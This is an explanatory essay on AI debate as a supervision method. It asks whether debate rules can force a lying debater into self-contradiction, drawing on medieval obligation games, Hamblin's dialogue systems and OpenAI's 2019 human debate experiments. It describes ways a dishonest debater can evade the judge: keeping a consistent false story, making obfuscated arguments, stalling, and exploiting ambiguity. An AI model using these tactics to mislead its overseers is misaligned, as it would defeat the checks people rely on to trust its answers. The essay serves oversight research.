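# Can a debate protocol force a debater into self-contradiction?

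## What it means to force a debater into contradiction

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers their supervisors cannot check alone. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue about a question in front of a judge, usually a person, who is less capable than they are or has less time. The judge picks one debater as the winner, and the other loses. Developers would train the systems on these wins and losses. Proponents hope that honesty will be the best way to win, since each debater gains by exposing the other's errors and lies.

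Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a debate game in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Both debaters see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. In one example, the question is where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice argues that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge follows this single line of argument to a point simple enough to settle, without surveying all the destinations. Their central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but they add that experiments are needed to find out whether this holds in a given setting.

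Irving and colleagues drew encouragement from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. A judge with modest computing power, working alone, can settle only questions it can answer quickly. If it is shown a proposed solution, it can also settle questions whose solutions are quick to check. They showed that the same judge, watching two perfect debaters, can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe this class is far larger than the other two.

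### Cornering a liar

One of their examples concerns counting prime numbers, and a small version of it shows the mechanism. Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, but there are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose the judge can add, and can test one number for primality, but has no time to do the whole count. The rules require Alice to say how many primes lie in each half of the range. If she gives the true figures, four up to 8 and two from 9 to 16, the judge can add them to get six and see that she has contradicted herself, so she says four and three instead.

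Bob challenges the upper half. Alice has to divide her three primes, and she says two are in 9–12 and one is in 13–16. Bob challenges 9–12, and she puts one prime in 9–10 and one in 11–12. Bob challenges 9–10, so she has to name the prime, and she says 9. The judge finds that 9 is 3 × 3, and Alice loses.

At every turn, Alice could either contradict a number she had already given or move the lie into a smaller range, which she could do only until the range was a single number. Each challenge halves the range, so a count up to a billion needs about thirty challenges. If Alice had given the correct count of six at the start, she could have answered every challenge from Bob without contradicting herself.

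A commitment is a statement, like Alice's "seven", that the opponent and the judge can hold a debater to later. Alice lost because she made a false statement that the judge could check. Her commitments mattered because they left her no other option.

### What counts as a contradiction

The simplest contradiction is a statement and its denial, such as "The bridge can carry ten tonnes" and later "The bridge cannot carry ten tonnes." A debater can also make statements that cannot all be true, although any two of them could be. For example, a debater might say that Ann is older than Ben, Ben is older than Carl, and Carl is older than Ann. A debater can also give inconsistent probabilities, such as a 70 percent chance of rain tomorrow and a 50 percent chance that it stays dry.

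These contradictions differ in how hard they are to find. Comparing statements two at a time will find a flat denial but not the circle of ages, which involves more than two statements, and twenty statements can be combined in more than a million ways. Inconsistencies between probabilities also vary in size. The rain forecast adds up to 120 percent, which is 20 points too many. A forecast of 70 and 31 percent is inconsistent by only one point, and hardly anyone would call the forecaster a liar.

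### What a debater can reply

A debate protocol specifies who may say what and when, and how the judge turns the exchange into rewards. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) defines protocols mathematically. Part of the definition is a function that takes the question, the two answers and all the arguments so far, and returns the set of arguments the next speaker may make. A reply from that set is legal. A legal reply is consistent if it can be true together with everything the debater has already said.

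A protocol may guarantee a debater any of the following at every point of the exchange.

- Some legal reply exists. This fails if, for instance, the rules forbid repetition and the debater has run out of new arguments.
- A consistent reply exists. Suppose a debater has said "I have never exaggerated a result" and must then answer yes or no to "Have you stopped exaggerating your results?" Both answers are legal, and both contradict the earlier statement.
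- A true reply is among the consistent ones. Put the same question to a debater who has never exaggerated but has not yet said so. Either answer now fits what the debater has said, and neither is true.
- The debater can find such a reply with the computing power it has.

True statements never contradict one another, so a debater who has said only true things can stay consistent whenever the rules let it tell the truth. A designer can ensure that they do by also allowing answers such as "the question rests on a false assumption". But honest debaters can make mistakes, and one early mistaken commitment can make the truth inconsistent with what the debater has already said. The debater must then either defend the mistake or contradict itself. Irving and colleagues considered a variant with a fresh agent for every step, partly so that no agent would have a motive to defend a predecessor's mistake.

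A debater can lose because she cannot find a consistent reply, even when one exists. Suppose Alice claims, correctly, that a 617-digit number is not prime. The number is the product of two large primes, and she can be confident that it is composite because the Miller-Rabin test quickly detects this without revealing the factors. Bob asks her to name a factor, and the rules require a whole number larger than 1 and smaller than the number itself. Many replies are legal, and at least one is both true and consistent with her claim, since a composite number has factors. But Alice cannot find such a reply, so she loses despite being honest and right. Numbers of this size protect online banking, and no one has publicly shown a practical way to factor them, as Cade Metz reports in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*.

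How much a debater can find depends on its computing power and the best known methods, even when the rules stay the same. According to Infobae's *Rumores de un avance clave de la Inteligencia Artificial en criptografía* (2026), an engineer at the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude in September 2026 to factor a 270-digit number, but factoring a 617-digit number would still take longer than the age of the universe with available methods.

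One remedy is to make "I don't know" a legal reply. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and then argues successfully that the ignorance is justified. Alice could admit that she cannot name a factor, then point to the test result as her justification. She must justify herself because a liar who calls a prime number composite could give the same excuse. Liars can also exploit the gap between knowing that something exists and being able to point to it by making obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate. Prover-estimator debate, covered in a later section, is a response to these arguments.

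A liar should also always have a legal reply, or the game stops, but should not always have a consistent one. If a liar can stay consistent at every turn, consistency checks alone will never expose the lie. A careful liar with a good memory can keep a story straight for a long time, and questions help expose the lie only when they lead to something the judge can verify, as Bob's did with the number 9.

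### Completeness and soundness

Two standard terms describe what a whole protocol achieves. Completeness is the guarantee that an honest debater defending a true claim can win. Soundness is the guarantee that an opponent can beat a debater who defends a false claim. In the formal version that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) use in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Alice argues that a claim is true, Bob argues that it is false, and the designer fixes two probabilities, *c* above one half and *s* below it:

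- if the claim is true and Alice plays honestly, the judge accepts it with probability at least *c*, whatever Bob does;
- if the claim is false and Bob plays honestly, the judge accepts it with probability at most *s*, whatever Alice does.

The definition limits the honest player's computing time but not the dishonest player's. Honest play must therefore be feasible with a realistic amount of computation, a requirement that the factoring example violates. The 2018 PSPACE result had no such requirement, since it allowed both debaters unlimited computation.

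A protocol that meets both conditions makes honesty a dominant strategy, meaning the best play whatever the opponent does. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) argue that training reaches dominant-strategy solutions more reliably than weaker ones, in which the honest player's winning strategy may depend in a complicated way on how the liar plays.

### What happens after a contradiction

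Suppose a debater does contradict itself. Protocols treat this in different ways, and an honest debater who slips fares very differently under each.

The rules can make a debater lose immediately for contradicting herself. In the holiday debate, if Alice answered Bali with "Wait, no...Hawaii!", Irving and colleagues would have her lose because she has abandoned Alaska. Their one experiment tested the effect of such a ban. The debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only the four or six pixels that the debaters took turns revealing. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. When the liar had to commit to a digit in advance, the honest debater won 88.9 percent of games with six pixels and 85.2 percent with four. When the liar didn't have to commit and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit, those figures fell to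 74.4 and 59.7 percent. Because the rules prevented lying about pixels, the comparison isolates the effect of holding the liar to one main claim. But the game is tiny, and it does not test whether anyone can enforce consistency across hundreds of statements in ordinary language.

A ban can be hard to enforce. Kovařík and Carey point out that a program can stop a debater from repeating the same words, but only the judge can stop it from restating an old point in new words. Similarly, a program can easily detect that "yes" contradicts "no", but someone has to decide whether two paragraphs contradict each other.

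Another way is to let the exchange continue and show the contradiction to the judge as evidence. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a long mathematical proof that the judge cannot follow. Alice accepts three statements about abstract objects and rejects a fourth that follows from them. A judge who has never heard of the objects can still see that her answers are inconsistent. This approach lets an honest debater explain an apparent conflict, but it relies on the judge to weigh the evidence, and the judge may do so badly. A judge moved by a debater's emotional point may go on believing it after the opponent has shown another of that debater's points to be misleading.

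When debaters answer in probabilities, the protocol can penalize a contradiction in proportion to its size, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) do in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. If a debater gives a claim a probability of 70 percent, then gives its sub-claims (the smaller claims into which the opponent has split it) probabilities that together imply 50 percent, the opponent can earn, on average, a reward proportional to the 20-point gap. To earn it, the opponent must have said in advance whether the first number was too high or too low. An honest debater whose estimates are slightly inconsistent loses little. But the penalty can be too small to deter a dishonest debater, who will accept a small inconsistency if the lie gains more than the penalty takes away.

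### Why training needs both sides

A protocol with only one of the two properties is easy to build. A judge who always believes Alice gives perfect completeness, and one who never believes her gives perfect soundness. Neither teaches her anything, because her reward doesn't depend on what she says.

Training also rewards debaters only for winning, with no separate record of who was honest. If liars can always find a safe reply, training rewards lying at least as much as honesty. If honest debaters keep getting trapped, it rewards whatever avoids the trap, such as giving vague answers or claiming ignorance on every hard question. Irving and colleagues recognised that debate is useless if the best play is to argue that nobody can know anything for certain. Designers would notice a system that always pleaded ignorance, but they might not notice one that failed to admit ignorance when it should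 have, if its opponent could not win by pointing that out.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set two requirements for a debate protocol. Both debaters must be honest when they play their best, and this must hold for debaters with realistic computing power, or training will never reach that point. The systems must also stay honest once they get there. Irving and colleagues worried about a cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies because there are none left to expose, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again.

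In the 2018 proposal, nobody has to lie, and both debaters may defend the same answer. Experiments often change this by assigning sides. The prompt in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) assigns each debater one of two opposing statements, requires it to stay consistent with that statement, and forbids it to concede. A debater with the false statement therefore cannot admit the truth without breaking the rules. Assigning sides helps test whether honest debaters beat liars, but it cannot show whether a debater free to choose would choose honesty.

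When designers cannot fully protect both sides, they have to decide who bears the risk. Li and colleagues let Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose Alice claims that a majority of 99 papers support her, with exactly 50 in favour. One bad paper among the 50 would reverse the result, and Bob would have to check all 50 to find it. Under this rule Alice loses, even if all 50 papers are sound.

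## Medieval obligation games and the dialogue rules that followed them

Medieval logicians studied a game called an *obligatio* (plural *obligationes*), in which one player takes on an obligation at the start, usually to defend a statement that both players know to be false. The other player then proposes a series of statements and tries to make him contradict himself.

The game flourished in European universities in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries. Some scholars see it as a classroom exercise, others as a tool for solving logical puzzles or a way of reasoning about how things would be if some fact were different. Read (2013), in *Obligations, Sophisms and Insolubles*, takes the games to be exercises in disputation, though no record of an actual one survives. He relies on an anonymous Oxford treatise of the 1330s, whose author wrote that the art trains a player not to grant two incompatible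 things. The author compared a good player to a liar, who needs a good memory to avoid contradicting himself.

### Burley's rules

The standard version comes from a treatise Walter Burley wrote in Oxford in 1302. He described six types of obligation. The main one, *positio*, has two players, the opponent and the respondent.

1. The opponent puts forward a starting statement, the positum. The respondent accepts it if it could be true, even though it is false. If he rejects it, the game does not start.
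2. The opponent proposes further statements, one at a time, and the respondent concedes, denies or doubts each one.
3. The game ends when the respondent contradicts himself or when the opponent calls *cedat tempus*, "time's up". The players may then go over his answers to see how well he did.

The positum and the respondent's answers are his commitments. Conceding a statement commits him to it, denying it commits him to its opposite, and doubting it commits him to nothing. Burley told the respondent how to answer each new statement:

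- if it follows from his commitments, he must concede it;
- if it conflicts with his commitments, he must deny it;
- if it does neither, it is "irrelevant", and he must answer from what he knows of the real world: concede it if it is true, deny it if it is false, and doubt it if he does not know.

In Read's example, the positum is "Every man is running". The opponent proposes "You are running". The respondent denies this because it is false and does not follow from the positum, since nobody has yet said that he is a man. The opponent then proposes "You are a man". This is true, but the respondent must deny it too, because he has accepted that every man is running and denied that he is running.

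A respondent who doubted every statement would never contradict himself, but Burley allowed him to doubt a statement only if his commitments neither implied it nor ruled it out and he did not know whether it was true.

### Why a consistent reply always exists

In *Medieval obligationes as logical games of consistency maintenance* (2005), Catarina Dutilh Novaes argues for reading Burley's version as a game whose aim is to stay consistent. The respondent loses if he grants a contradictory set of statements and wins if he avoids this until time is called. She later argued, with a short proof, that he always has a winning strategy if the positum is possible.

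The respondent starts with a single commitment, the positum, which could be true. Whenever his commitments could all be true together, there is a possible situation in which they all are. Any statement the opponent proposes next is either true or false in that situation. If the respondent concedes it when it is true there and denies it when it is false, his commitments can still all be true together. No number of questions can therefore force him into contradiction.

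Burley's rules also always give the respondent a safe answer. If the new statement follows from his commitments, it is true in every situation where they are true, so conceding it is safe. If it conflicts with them, its denial follows, so denying it is safe. If it is irrelevant, both answers are safe, and he can answer according to whether the statement is actually true. Read notes that the reasoning closely resembles Lindenbaum's lemma, the standard result in modern logic that any consistent set of statements can be extended, one statement at a time, into a consistent set that contains either each statement or its denial.

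The result means that a protocol that checks only consistency can miss false claims. A debater with enough computing power can defend a false claim against any number of questions if the claim could have been true. "The bridge is safe" is such a claim. Alice's claim that there are seven primes up to 16 could not have been true, because arithmetic rules it out.

The proof assumes that the positum is possible, that each statement is definitely true or false, and that each statement keeps the same meaning and truth value throughout the game. Burley discussed several cases in which one of these assumptions may fail.

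In one type of game, the players give a word a new meaning. Suppose they agree that the letter A means "ass" in a true sentence, "man" in a false one, and "man or not a man" in a doubtful one. The opponent then proposes "You are A". The respondent may concede, deny or doubt this, and all three replies are bad. If he concedes it, he grants that he is an ass. If he denies it, he denies that he is a man. If he doubts it, he doubts something that must be true. Burley advised respondents never to accept such a stipulation.

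Facts can also change during the game. Suppose a respondent truthfully concedes "You are sitting" and then stands up. If the opponent proposes the statement again, it is now false, but the respondent is already committed to it. Burley ruled that all answers refer to the same instant, so the respondent should concede it again. Without such a rule, an honest debater who changes his answers as the facts change will look inconsistent.

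Statements about the rules themselves cause subtler problems. In *Obligationes as Formal Dialogue Systems*, Uckelman works through an example in which the respondent is not in Rome and the positum is "You are in Rome, or you must concede that you are in Rome".

1. The opponent proposes "You must concede that you are in Rome". Nothing so far requires this, so the respondent denies it.
2. The opponent proposes "'You are in Rome' follows from the positum and the opposite of something you have correctly denied". This looks like plain logic, since the respondent has just denied one half of the positum and only the other half is left. He concedes it.
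3. The opponent proposes the first statement again. The respondent has denied it, but his second answer implies that he must now concede that he is in Rome.

Burley argued that the respondent should have denied the second statement because it conflicts with his first denial. The respondent could have replied consistently at each step, but he gave the answer that looked obviously right and ended up contradicting himself. Debaters who can argue about the rules of their own debate face the same danger.

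### What it costs to find the reply

The proof guarantees that a consistent reply exists, but it doesn't show how hard that reply is to find. Under Burley's rules, the respondent has to work out whether each new statement follows from his commitments, contradicts them, or does neither.

In propositional logic, which builds complex statements from simple ones with "and", "or" and "not", the respondent could check consistency by trying every way of making the simple statements true or false. Forty simple statements give more than a trillion combinations. Programs called SAT solvers use better methods and handle many large cases quickly, but Stephen Cook showed in 1971 that checking consistency is NP-complete. If someone supplies a situation that makes all the statements true, it is quick to check, but a method that quickly found such a situation in every case would also quickly solve every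 other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which remains open, so the respondent has no known method that would always find his reply efficiently.

Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can settle every case if statements can also use "every" and "some" over an unlimited number of things. Uckelman makes the related criticism that nobody can implement Dutilh Novaes's reconstruction as it stands, because it does not specify how the players work out what follows from what, or what knowledge they share.

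The respondent can stay consistent with less effort if he ignores Burley's third rule. He can imagine one complete situation in which the positum is true and answer every question according to it. His answers cannot conflict, because they are all true in the same possible situation. Finding that situation may be hard, but it is easy for a positum like "You are in Rome", and each answer after that takes little work.

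Dutilh Novaes rejected this as a model of the medieval game because the players' language was too rich for anyone to settle the truth of every sentence in advance, and because the respondent did not know the positum until the game began. A liar in an AI debate may have more time to prepare, and may need to settle only the details the opponent is likely to ask about.

If an opponent points to three statements that cannot all be true, the judge can check them easily. But a contradiction spread over hundreds of statements may have no short proof, and then both the opponent and the judge may miss it.

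### How the order of questions changes the answers

Burley's rules keep a respondent consistent, but they do not determine which propositions he ends up granting. Let the positum *p* be "You are in Rome", and let *q* be "You are a bishop". Both are false, and they are logically independent.

Suppose the opponent first proposes "You are not in Rome, or you are a bishop", that is, "not *p*, or *q*". This neither follows from the positum nor conflicts with it, so the respondent must judge it by the facts. He is not actually in Rome, so the statement is true and he must concede it. The opponent then proposes "You are a bishop". The positum commits the respondent to being in Rome, which rules out the first half of the statement he conceded, so he must concede that he is a bishop.

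Now suppose the opponent starts with "You are a bishop". It is irrelevant and false, so the respondent denies it. When the opponent then proposes "You are not in Rome, or you are a bishop", the respondent is committed to both halves being false, so he must deny the whole statement, although it is true.

Both games are consistent throughout. In one the respondent is a bishop in Rome, and in the other he is in Rome but is not a bishop. The trick works for any falsehood compatible with a false positum. Burley listed this as a useful rule and was not troubled by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes* explains that for him the game was about the logical relations between sentences, not about what is true.

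The respondent's answer to a proposition can change within one game. Suppose the positum is "The king is sitting, or you are running". The opponent proposes "The king is sitting", and the respondent, who doesn't know whether this is true, doubts it. The opponent then proposes "You are running", which the respondent denies as false. When the opponent proposes "The king is sitting" again, the respondent must concede it, because the positum can no longer be true otherwise. The respondent can move from doubt to a definite answer in this way, but he can never deny a proposition he has already conceded.

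An examiner can use the order effect to test a respondent by having two copies of him questioned separately. Suppose both copies start from the same positum and follow Burley's rules perfectly. If their opponents propose statements in different orders, one copy may concede that he is a bishop and the other deny it. The copies then contradict each other, although neither has contradicted himself. The test catches only liars who make up their story as they go, because a debater who reports what is true gives the same answer in any order, and so does a liar who has settled on one complete imaginary situation in advance.

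Richard Kilvington, who wrote in Oxford in the 1320s, objected to the bishop trick. He thought that a respondent who has accepted "You are in Rome" should answer as he would if he really were in Rome. Being in Rome would not make him a bishop, so he should not grant that he is one. On this view the order of the questions does not matter, because the respondent describes one imagined situation throughout, as the well-prepared liar does. But he has to know what would be true if he were in Rome, which he cannot work out by logic alone. The anonymous Oxford writer of the 1330s developed the idea into a full set of rules, but later writers did not take it up.

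### Swyneshed's alternative

Roger Swyneshed, writing in the early 1330s, removed the order effect in a different way. He kept Burley's three kinds of answer but told the respondent to compare each new statement with the positum alone, ignoring earlier answers. A respondent who follows Swyneshed has much less to remember and check, and always gives the same answer to the same statement.

The price is that his answers can add up to a contradiction. Suppose the positum is "You are in Rome" and today is Tuesday. The opponent proposes the following statements:

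1. "You are in Rome." The respondent concedes it, because it is the positum.
2. "Today is Tuesday." It is irrelevant and true, so he concedes it.
3. "You are in Rome and today is Tuesday." This does not follow from the positum, which has nothing to do with the day of the week, and does not conflict with it either. In fact he is not in Rome, so the statement is false, and he denies it.

The respondent has granted two statements and denied their conjunction. Swyneshed knew that his rules had this result and accepted it. He also accepted that the respondent may grant an "or" statement and deny both of its parts.

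An earlier edition of the encyclopedia entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes* (2003), separates several things that people might mean by consistency. Burley and Swyneshed protect the respondent in different ways:

| Do the rules ensure that... | Burley | Swyneshed |
|---|---|---|
| he never has to concede an impossible statement? | Yes | Yes |
| he never has to concede both a statement and its denial? | Yes | Yes |
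| everything he concedes can be true together? | Yes | No |
| he always gives the same answer to the same statement? | No | Yes |

Swyneshed's respondent can contradict himself only across three or more answers, so a judge who compared answers two at a time would never catch him. The respondent accepts a statement either because it follows from the positum or because it is a fact compatible with the positum. Any two consequences of the positum can be true together, as can any two facts, or a consequence of the positum and a fact compatible with it.

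These contradictions always involve both kinds of answer. If the judge kept one list of what follows from the positum and another of what the respondent takes to be fact, each list would be consistent. The statements about Rome and Tuesday clash only because the first belongs to the imagined situation and the others to the real one. An honest debater who argues "suppose my opponent is right" also moves between the imagined situation and the real one, so a judge who puts all of the debater's statements on one list will find contradictions that are not there.

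Medieval logicians were divided between Burley's and Swyneshed's theories. Robert Fland described both and let respondents choose. Richard Lavenham adopted Swyneshed's, while Ralph Strode strongly rejected parts of it. By the end of the fourteenth century, Burley's approach was mainstream. Dutilh Novaes (2006) treats Swyneshed's version as a different game, which tests whether the respondent can recognise what follows from the positum.

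### Hamblin's obligation game

The Australian logician Charles Hamblin revived the study of dialogue rules in his book *Fallacies* (1970) and in a paper the following year. Mackenzie (2011), in *What Hamblin's Book Fallacies Was About*, argues that Hamblin used fallacies, which were not his main concern, to illustrate how hard questions about logic become easier to handle when treated as questions about dialogue.

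In the 1971 paper, Hamblin defined a dialogue as a numbered sequence of moves, each consisting of a speaker and a type of utterance. *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) uses a similar definition. A dialogue ends when the protocol allows no further move, so a debater can run out of legal replies only if the designer's rules allow a position with no legal reply.

Hamblin's *Fallacies* contains a formal version of the medieval disputation, which he called the obligation game. Uckelman calls it rudimentary and notes that it covers only one medieval variant, William of Sherwood's. Pavlova (2017), in *What Hamblin's Formal Dialectic Tells About the Medieval Logical Disputation*, found that Hamblin's game can also trap the respondent. In the medieval game, the respondent accepts the positum first and then deals with the proposed statements one at a time. In Hamblin's version,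 the opponent's first move contains a list of "actual facts", the positum and the first proposed statement, and the respondent must accept all of these or refuse to play. If he accepts, he must then affirm or deny each statement, since he is no longer allowed to doubt.

Pavlova illustrates the trap with an argument from the philosopher Boethius. The facts include "Everything that exists tends toward the good" and "Everything tends toward its like". The positum is that things are good only "by participation", meaning that they share in goodness without being good in themselves. The respondent accepts the facts and the positum, and concedes the first proposed statement, that things tend toward the good. The positum then requires him to deny that things are good in themselves, and the list of facts requires him to concede that everything tends toward its like. But things that tend toward their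 like and are not good in themselves do not tend toward the good, so when the opponent proposes the first statement again, the respondent has to deny what he has already conceded.

The respondent had lost before he gave any answer of his own, because the facts and the positum already contradicted each other. Burley's respondent would have survived the same questions, because he treats facts as background knowledge and uses them only when his commitments leave a question open. After conceding that things tend toward the good and denying that they are good in themselves, he would have denied that everything tends toward its like, because that claim by then conflicted with his commitments. In Pavlova's reconstruction of Hamblin's game, the respondent cannot do this, because the facts are among his commitments from the start.

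This does not contradict the proof that a consistent reply always exists, because the proof assumes consistent commitments at the start. Hamblin's respondent could refuse the package, but only after checking all of it for consistency before the first question. Pavlova also notes that Hamblin named no penalty for an incorrect answer, so it is unclear how strongly the rules bind the respondent.

A list of agreed facts could be useful in an AI debate. If everything on the list is true, it can force a liar into self-contradiction, but never a debater who says only true things. However, a mistake on the list can do the same to an honest debater before the debate begins.

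### Withdrawing a commitment

Hamblin's more general system, which he called formal dialectic, treats contradiction much less severely. Both players, White and Black, ask questions and make statements, and each has a commitment store, a public record of his commitments. Walton (2011), in *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System*, quotes Hamblin's 1971 definition, under which a speaker is committed to what he says, what he agrees to when others say it, and what clearly follows from these. He need not believe any of it. Prakken gives the example of an accused man who publicly defends his innocence while knowing he is guilty.

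A player can make a statement, ask whether something is true, or ask "Why?" to call on the other player to support a claim. He can also say "No commitment" to remove a statement from his own commitment store. When a player is committed to both a statement and its denial, the other can say "Resolve", which requires the first player to give up one of them.

Pavlova replays Boethius's argument under these rules. Black again says that things tend toward the good, denies that they are good in themselves and accepts that everything tends toward its like. White asks him to accept that if his last two answers are right, things do not tend toward the good. He agrees. White repeats the first question, and this time Black says things do not tend toward the good, so his store now contains a contradiction. White demands that he resolve it, and he withdraws his first answer. The respondent lost the obligation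 game to the same argument, but here Black has changed his mind and the conversation continues.

Hamblin did not specify how a dialogue in this system ends or who wins it. He also described the system as "semantically open", meaning that the rules never unconditionally force a speaker to make any particular statement, even a logical truth. A debater can therefore always avoid being forced into self-contradiction. The system suits two people who are trying to find out what they think, but it gives no verdict to a judge who has to assign rewards.

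Jim Mackenzie's system DC, published in 1979, spells out these ideas in more detail. Bench-Capon, Geldard and Leng (2000), in *A method for the computational modelling of dialectical argument with dialogue games*, give its rules as a list of moves with conditions for using them. A statement goes into both players' stores as soon as one of them makes it, and the hearer has to withdraw it if he disagrees. A player who hears "Why?" must give a reason that the questioner is not also challenging, withdraw the claim, or show that the questioner's own commitments imply it. This stops anyone from arguing in a circle. A player may demand that the other resolve an inconsistency in two cases:

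- The other player's commitments are "immediately" inconsistent. He must withdraw one of the conflicting statements.
- The other player has challenged or withdrawn something that follows immediately from his commitments. He must accept it after all or withdraw one of the commitments that imply it.

"Immediately" means roughly in a single step that the players recognise as basic logic. Suppose a debater is committed to four statements: the bridge failed its inspection; if it failed its inspection, it is closed to lorries; if it is closed to lorries, the factory is cut off; and the factory is not cut off. They cannot all be true, but the opponent cannot yet demand a resolution, because no single step shows the conflict. So the opponent first asks whether the bridge is closed to lorries. If the debater refuses to commit himself, the second rule requires him to accept that it is closed or give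 up one of the first two statements. If he accepts that it is closed, the opponent asks in the same way whether the factory is cut off. If the debater accepts that too, he is committed to a statement and its denial, and the first rule applies.

Under these rules, nobody has to check a whole store for consistency. *Dialethic Dialogue* (1998), which studies a later system based on Hamblin's and Mackenzie's, states that a store need not be consistent and that an inconsistency matters only when another player notices it and demands a resolution. The opponent looks for contradictions and can present any he finds in steps that a weak judge could follow, but a contradiction that nobody finds has no effect.

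The right to withdraw lets an honest debater correct an early mistake. But each of her opponent's statements becomes her commitment until she objects, so she must watch everything he says, and the more false statements he makes, the more commitments she has to withdraw.

Dishonest debaters benefit from withdrawal at least as much. The man defending the bridge can withdraw his statement that it failed its inspection. Forbidding a debater to withdraw his main claim, much as Irving and colleagues made the liar commit to one digit, would not be enough. If the main claim could be true, he can keep it and withdraw any other statement that conflicts with it, as often as he likes. DC does not prevent this. Bench-Capon and colleagues point out that DC has no final state, because a player may always put forward something new, so an argument can go on indefinitely. They also found its dialogues too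 stilted for modelling realistic argument, because the rules tie them so closely to formal proof. Withdrawals help to expose a liar only if they count against him, for instance because the judge sees them and trusts him less.

Withdrawing one of two contradictory statements does not always remove the contradiction. *Dialethic Dialogue* reproduces an imagined conversation, written by the philosopher John Woods, between Bertrand Russell and Gottlob Frege. Frege had tried to derive arithmetic from axioms that, as Russell discovered, led to contradiction. Russell considers the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If it exists, it both is and is not a member of itself. As the rule requires, they withdraw "it is a member of itself". But the statement they keep, that it is not a member of itself, immediately implies the one they withdrew, so the contradiction returns. They escape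 only by going back to an earlier commitment and denying that the set exists.

Frege had not noticed that his axioms contradicted each other. A rule that made a debater lose for any contradiction would have punished him for an honest mistake, while the rule of withdrawing one conflicting statement would have kept leading him back to the same contradiction. He needed to trace it to the assumption that produced it.

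Some philosophers, known as dialetheists, would refuse even that way out. They hold that a few contradictions, including Russell's, are true. Woods's characters rely on the principle that every statement is either true or false, and DC's successors do not let anyone withdraw or challenge a basic principle of logic. A dialetheist playing by those rules could therefore not legally dispute such a principle.

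## Cross-examination in OpenAI's debates between people

In Hamblin's system, a player who wants to drop a commitment has to say so. But a debater can abandon a claim without saying so by keeping its words and changing what they mean. Researchers at OpenAI ran into this problem in 2019, when they held debates between people to find out which rules would make honesty win. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the debates and the researchers' remedy, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know what has happened since.

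The people stood in for AI systems that know more than their supervisors. A physicist paid according to how good her answers look to a layperson has little reason to make them correct, and the same problem arises with an AI system trained on lay approval. The researchers hoped that rules that reliably get honest answers out of human experts would also work for AI.

### The experiments

Each debate had two debaters who understood a physics puzzle and a judge who didn't. One debater defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a clearly worse one.

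The puzzles came from the book *Thinking Physics*. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. It stays the same. The researchers wanted puzzles that attentive judges often got wrong, that needed little calculation and that no single argument could settle. They also wanted debaters to understand why the answer was right. A question about slinkies did not qualify, because videos showed what happens but nobody on the team could explain why.

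OpenAI's researchers first planned to show transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and compare their accuracy with that of people who had read no arguments or only one explanation. But the workers tended to rush. The researchers then tried able, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still didn't work reliably.

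So the OpenAI researchers set a harder target: judges should pick the right answer more than 90 percent of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. In theory, an honest debater can always steer the debate towards the flaw in the other side's argument. If that were true in practice, judges would almost always be right, and the honest debater's advantage would be obvious without statistics.

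The team mostly debated among themselves, looked for ways dishonest debaters were winning, and changed the rules to stop them. Their evidence for each new rule is a set of worked examples and their own impression that it helped. They did not report how often judges reached the target.

### Dodging the question

In the early debates, the two sides took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time. Dishonest debaters ignored questions or claimed they were too vague to answer. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and added a question of his own. Barnes and colleagues say he was pretending not to understand in order to stall.

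Judges found it hard to keep track of which objections each side had answered. Dishonest debaters could also win by breaking the problem down in a misleading way, then making a series of claims that were each true but pointed to the wrong answer.

A more attentive judge would not have solved the problem. In an interview with Filan (2021), Elizabeth Barnes described a judge listening to two physicists who each say that the other has made a mistake. The judge cannot tell which alleged mistake to look into, but the debaters know which one is real. The researchers therefore wrote rules that use the debaters' knowledge to narrow the debate:

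1. Each debater supports a position with two to four claims, using at most 250 characters in total.
2. Each debater may object to any of the other's claims, or to the way they fit together.
3. The debater facing an objection either accepts it or challenges it.
4. The next round is about one of the challenged objections and nothing else.
5. When no challenged objection remains, or the debate reaches its maximum number of rounds, the judge decides who won the last round. That debater wins the whole debate.

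In 2019 the dishonest debater chose which objection to pursue, because the researchers wanted to test the rules under unfavourable conditions. In a later version, a debater could give up a small part of their score to make that choice. Barnes told Filan that an honest debater who does this will regain the points when the debate reaches the flaw, while a dishonest one will keep giving up points to look for a mistake that isn't there.

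### One phrase, two meanings

Narrowing the debate made another problem, ambiguity, worse. Judges now saw small pieces of an argument without much of their context, and a phrase could mean different things in different pieces.

Suppose an iceberg with a large air bubble inside is floating in a tub that is full to the brim, and the air escapes. Alice, who is dishonest, argues that the iceberg then sinks lower, so its displacement increases and water spills over the edge. Her argument has two parts:

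- the iceberg's displacement increases;
- if its displacement increases, water spills over.

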